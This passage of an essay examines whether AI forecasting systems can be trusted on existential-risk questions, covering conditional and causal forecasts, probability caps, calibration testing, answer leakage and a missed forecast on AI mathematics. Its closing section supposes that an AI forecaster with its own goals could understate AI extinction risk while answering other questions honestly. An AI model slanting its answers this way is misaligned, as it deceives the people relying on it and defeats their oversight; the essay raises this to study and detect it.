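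The treaty halves the risk in both situations, yet the correct conditional forecasts make it appear to more than double the risk. To find the treaty's effect, we have to keep the chance of a warning sign at 20% whether or not governments sign. The risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% with a treaty and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% without one.

A causal forecast is therefore a combination of conditional forecasts, and AI could make many more of these than people can. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast all of them, but an AI system could, at a higher cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works.

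Someone still has to choose the right background facts. If the treaty works by slowing AI development, a forecaster who holds the speed of development constant will conclude that the treaty does nothing. Considering more combinations of facts can't help if the forecaster has left out the most important fact.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to measure causal skill. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and see how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing, such as whether two players make peace, and replay the game to measure the effect. The same method could test small probabilities. In a thousand replays, an event with a 3% chance should happen about 30 times, and one with a 0.4% chance about four times.

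Alexander describes the method but gives no results. He accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions could be similar in both. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but every replay of a game follows the same rules, and nobody knows what rules govern human extinction. Good results would show that an AI system can tell causes from correlations, but not that it knows what would cause extinction.

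### Very small probabilities

Some AI forecasters have a built-in limit on how small a probability they can give. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey of bot developers, 38% of the prize-winners set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts. Among the winners, setting these limits was linked to higher scores.

A cap makes sense in a tournament that uses logarithmic scores. Suppose a bot lowers a forecast from 1% to 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the bot gains about 0.9 points on FutureEval's scale, and if it does, the bot loses about 230. The lower forecast improves the bot's score on average only if such events happen less than about once in 250 times. A bot that sometimes misreads questions could easily be wrong more often than that.

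The same cap could determine a bot's forecast on extinction. A bot with a floor of 1% can't give the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, however good its research is. An organisation should ask the developer about such limits before it uses the bot's forecast.

AI makes it much more practical to test skill on rare events. Distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 3% from one who says 0.4% takes about 690 independent questions. When Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's system, a forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so 690 would cost about $5,500. If the true chance were 0.3% and the other forecaster said 0.04%, the test would need about 7,100 questions and cost about $57,000, roughly what a human team might charge for one or two questions.

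To test whether an AI system's 0.3% forecasts come true about three times in a thousand, organisers would have to find thousands of unrelated questions about rare events, such as coups or factory explosions, and judge the outcomes almost perfectly. But most of these kinds of events would have many past cases, so a good score would be weaker evidence of how well the system forecasts dangers that have never occurred.

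### Forecasting AI progress

An estimate of extinction risk from AI depends partly on how fast AI improves. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 "top human and AI superforecasters" gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one.

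The forecast failed within months. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

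Alexander names neither the forecasters nor the exact question, and the wording could matter a great deal. Two similar questions set much stricter tests:

| Question | What has to happen | Forecast | Would a 2026 proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 forecast, as Alexander describes it | AI solves a problem in 2026 | 5% | Yes |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | AI solves a problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | About 20% by 2030 | Not before late 2028 |
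| Metaculus | AI "operating independently" solves a problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030 | Only if AI did the work independently |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the panel's rule. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released computer code and no ordinary paper, so the two years may not have started. As of June 2026, the Metaculus (2024) figure came from only 17 forecasters, whose median date was December 2035.

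If the summer question used a rule like the Clay Institute's, 5% was too high. If it asked only whether AI would solve a problem, as Alexander implies, the forecast was badly wrong. In that case, someone undecided between that forecaster and another who said 50% should favour the second by ten to one, at least on AI and mathematics.

The 5% is close to the historical rate of 4% a year, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years. Looking for such rates is one of the best habits of short-run forecasters, but it fails when something new is producing the results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to a similar mistake. He had given a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

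AI forecasters may have an extra handicap here. Their training text ends months before anyone uses them, so most of what they have learned about AI describes weaker systems than today's. A search tool can find the latest results, but most of the commentary it finds will also be out of date. This is a plausible cause of low forecasts, but one miss shared by humans and AI can't confirm it.

The interview about the panel's question also shows that tournament skill can differ from what a policymaker needs. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%, which he expected to help his Brier score. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% was an excellent answer to the question asked, but it could have badly misled someone who wanted to know how soon AI would be this capable.

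### When AI and people agree

A chatbot can give a probability of human extinction by 2100 in seconds, and agreement with published human estimates may seem reassuring. Astral Codex Ten expressed this reaction to forecasts on a less dramatic question, whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

The agreement suggests that none of the three made a gross error. But the AI systems were trained on public writing and searched public web pages, and the human presumably read much of the same material, so the three forecasts together may carry little more information than one.

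The problem is worse for extinction questions because much of the discussion refers back to a few well-known estimates, such as those in *The Precipice* and the 2022 tournament. A model that gives a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI may have reasoned its way to that figure, or it may have repeated the tournament experts' median. It could give the same figure a hundred times in either case, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily independent of the published estimates.

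An organisation can look for signs that a system is copying published estimates. It can ask about a year with no famous estimate, such as 2063, and check that the answer is lower than the one for 2100. It can also show the system the superforecasters' 0.38% in one run and the experts' 3% in another. If the answer moves most of the way to whichever figure was shown, the system's forecast adds little to the existing ones. The organisation can also ask for both percentages and odds, since members of the public gave very different answers in the two formats.

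### Why old questions make poor tests

Nobody can wait until 2100 to score these systems, and old questions are a poor test because a model may have learned the answers in training. Any current model, for example, learned the answer to Tetlock's 1997 question about which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 25 years. Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably help, because that knowledge also affects how it interprets the earlier evidence.

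The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, including one about whether something will happen by 2050. That question can only have resolved this early if the event happened, so the deadline gives away the answer. Past questions about extinction leak the opposite answer, because the answer to all of them is "no".

A model trained only on text from before 1997 could take Tetlock's test fairly. But it would have much less training data than a modern system, so its score would be a poor guide to the AI forecasters an organisation might use. Live tests avoid all these leaks, but it would take 25 years to score 25-year forecasts this way.

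### Thousands of forecasts, trained on fast feedback

The best argument for using AI on existential-risk questions is that an organisation can question it at a length that would exhaust people. It can ask for the risk from each cause in each decade, along with hundreds of conditional forecasts, and check whether the answers are consistent. This would expose the mistake in the nuclear example. If a system gives a 2% chance of war and a 0.1% chance of extinction if war happens, those answers imply an overall risk of 0.002%. If it separately puts that overall risk at 0.1%, at least one of its answers is wrong.

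An organisation can also rerun the same system from the start with one fact changed, to find out which assumptions affect the estimate most. People can't do this properly because they remember their first answer.

Consistency checks can expose a bad set of forecasts, but they can't show which of two consistent sets is more accurate, even when the sets differ tenfold. If a system divided every extinction estimate by ten, the risks from separate causes would still add up to the total, and the risk by 2050 would still be lower than the risk by 2100.

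The main argument against relying on AI is that developers have tuned it to questions that resolve quickly. They choose scaffolds by their scores on resolved questions, and some, including Mantic, train models directly on such questions. Training can therefore teach a model to expect slow change, just as tournaments may teach people to, and developers won't be able to tell from the scores if that expectation becomes wrong over decades.

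Whether better AI could overcome this depends partly on how predictable the distant future is. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that most things people want to forecast are hard to predict, like next month's weather, so AI will soon beat people, but only slightly. He bases this on a study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets barely beat simple models on American football, baseball and film revenues.

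*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports analysis. The essay also suggests that some long-range questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, may depend very little on chance. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough could already know most of the answer.

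Extinction from AI may be partly like that, since it depends on facts about how advanced systems behave. Nuclear war seems more like the weather, because an accident or one leader's mood could start it. So a much better forecast of AI risk than anyone can make today may be possible. But if an AI system produced one that differed sharply from human estimates, the system's record on short-run questions would not show whether it had found something important or made a mistake.

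### Can people correct the AI?

People can correct some of these weaknesses. A forecaster who understands conditional probability can catch a misread question, and a specialist can suggest background facts for a causal forecast or supply unpublished information. These contributions are useful because others can check them without waiting for the outcome.

People are less likely to correct the final probability, because they share many of the AI's likely errors. Both groups underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics. Averaging doesn't correct a shared error, since a human forecast of 5% and an AI forecast of 5% still average to 5%.

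People also can't easily tell when to overrule the AI. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blog's author, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that AI forecasters aren't reliable on this kind of question. He may well be right, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on AI. But he admitted that he had rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they really challenged his worldview.

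On short-run questions, a team would soon learn whether such decisions helped, but a team forecasting extinction never will.

### A stake in the answer

Forecasts of AI risk could influence how governments regulate the companies that build the forecasting models. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems, unlike traders in prediction markets, "aren't after your money", which is a fair point about most questions but less reassuring on AI risk. A developer might train its models to sound calm about AI, or to stress its dangers, and unintentionally change their forecasts. A more capable system might also have goals that a high estimate of AI risk would threaten.

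An AI system could forecast elections and share prices honestly and still distort its answer on whether AI will cause extinction, where no outcome will reveal the distortion. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval could rule this out.

Researchers could compare models from several companies on matched questions about AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. If one company's models gave unusually low estimates only for AI, or only for the risks from that company's own systems, that would be a reason to suspect bias but not proof of it, because the models might have learned different facts. The comparison would also miss any bias that all the models share. Human specialists can have a stake too, since some work for AI companies and others have built careers on warning about them. But an organisation can at least ask specialists to declare their interests.
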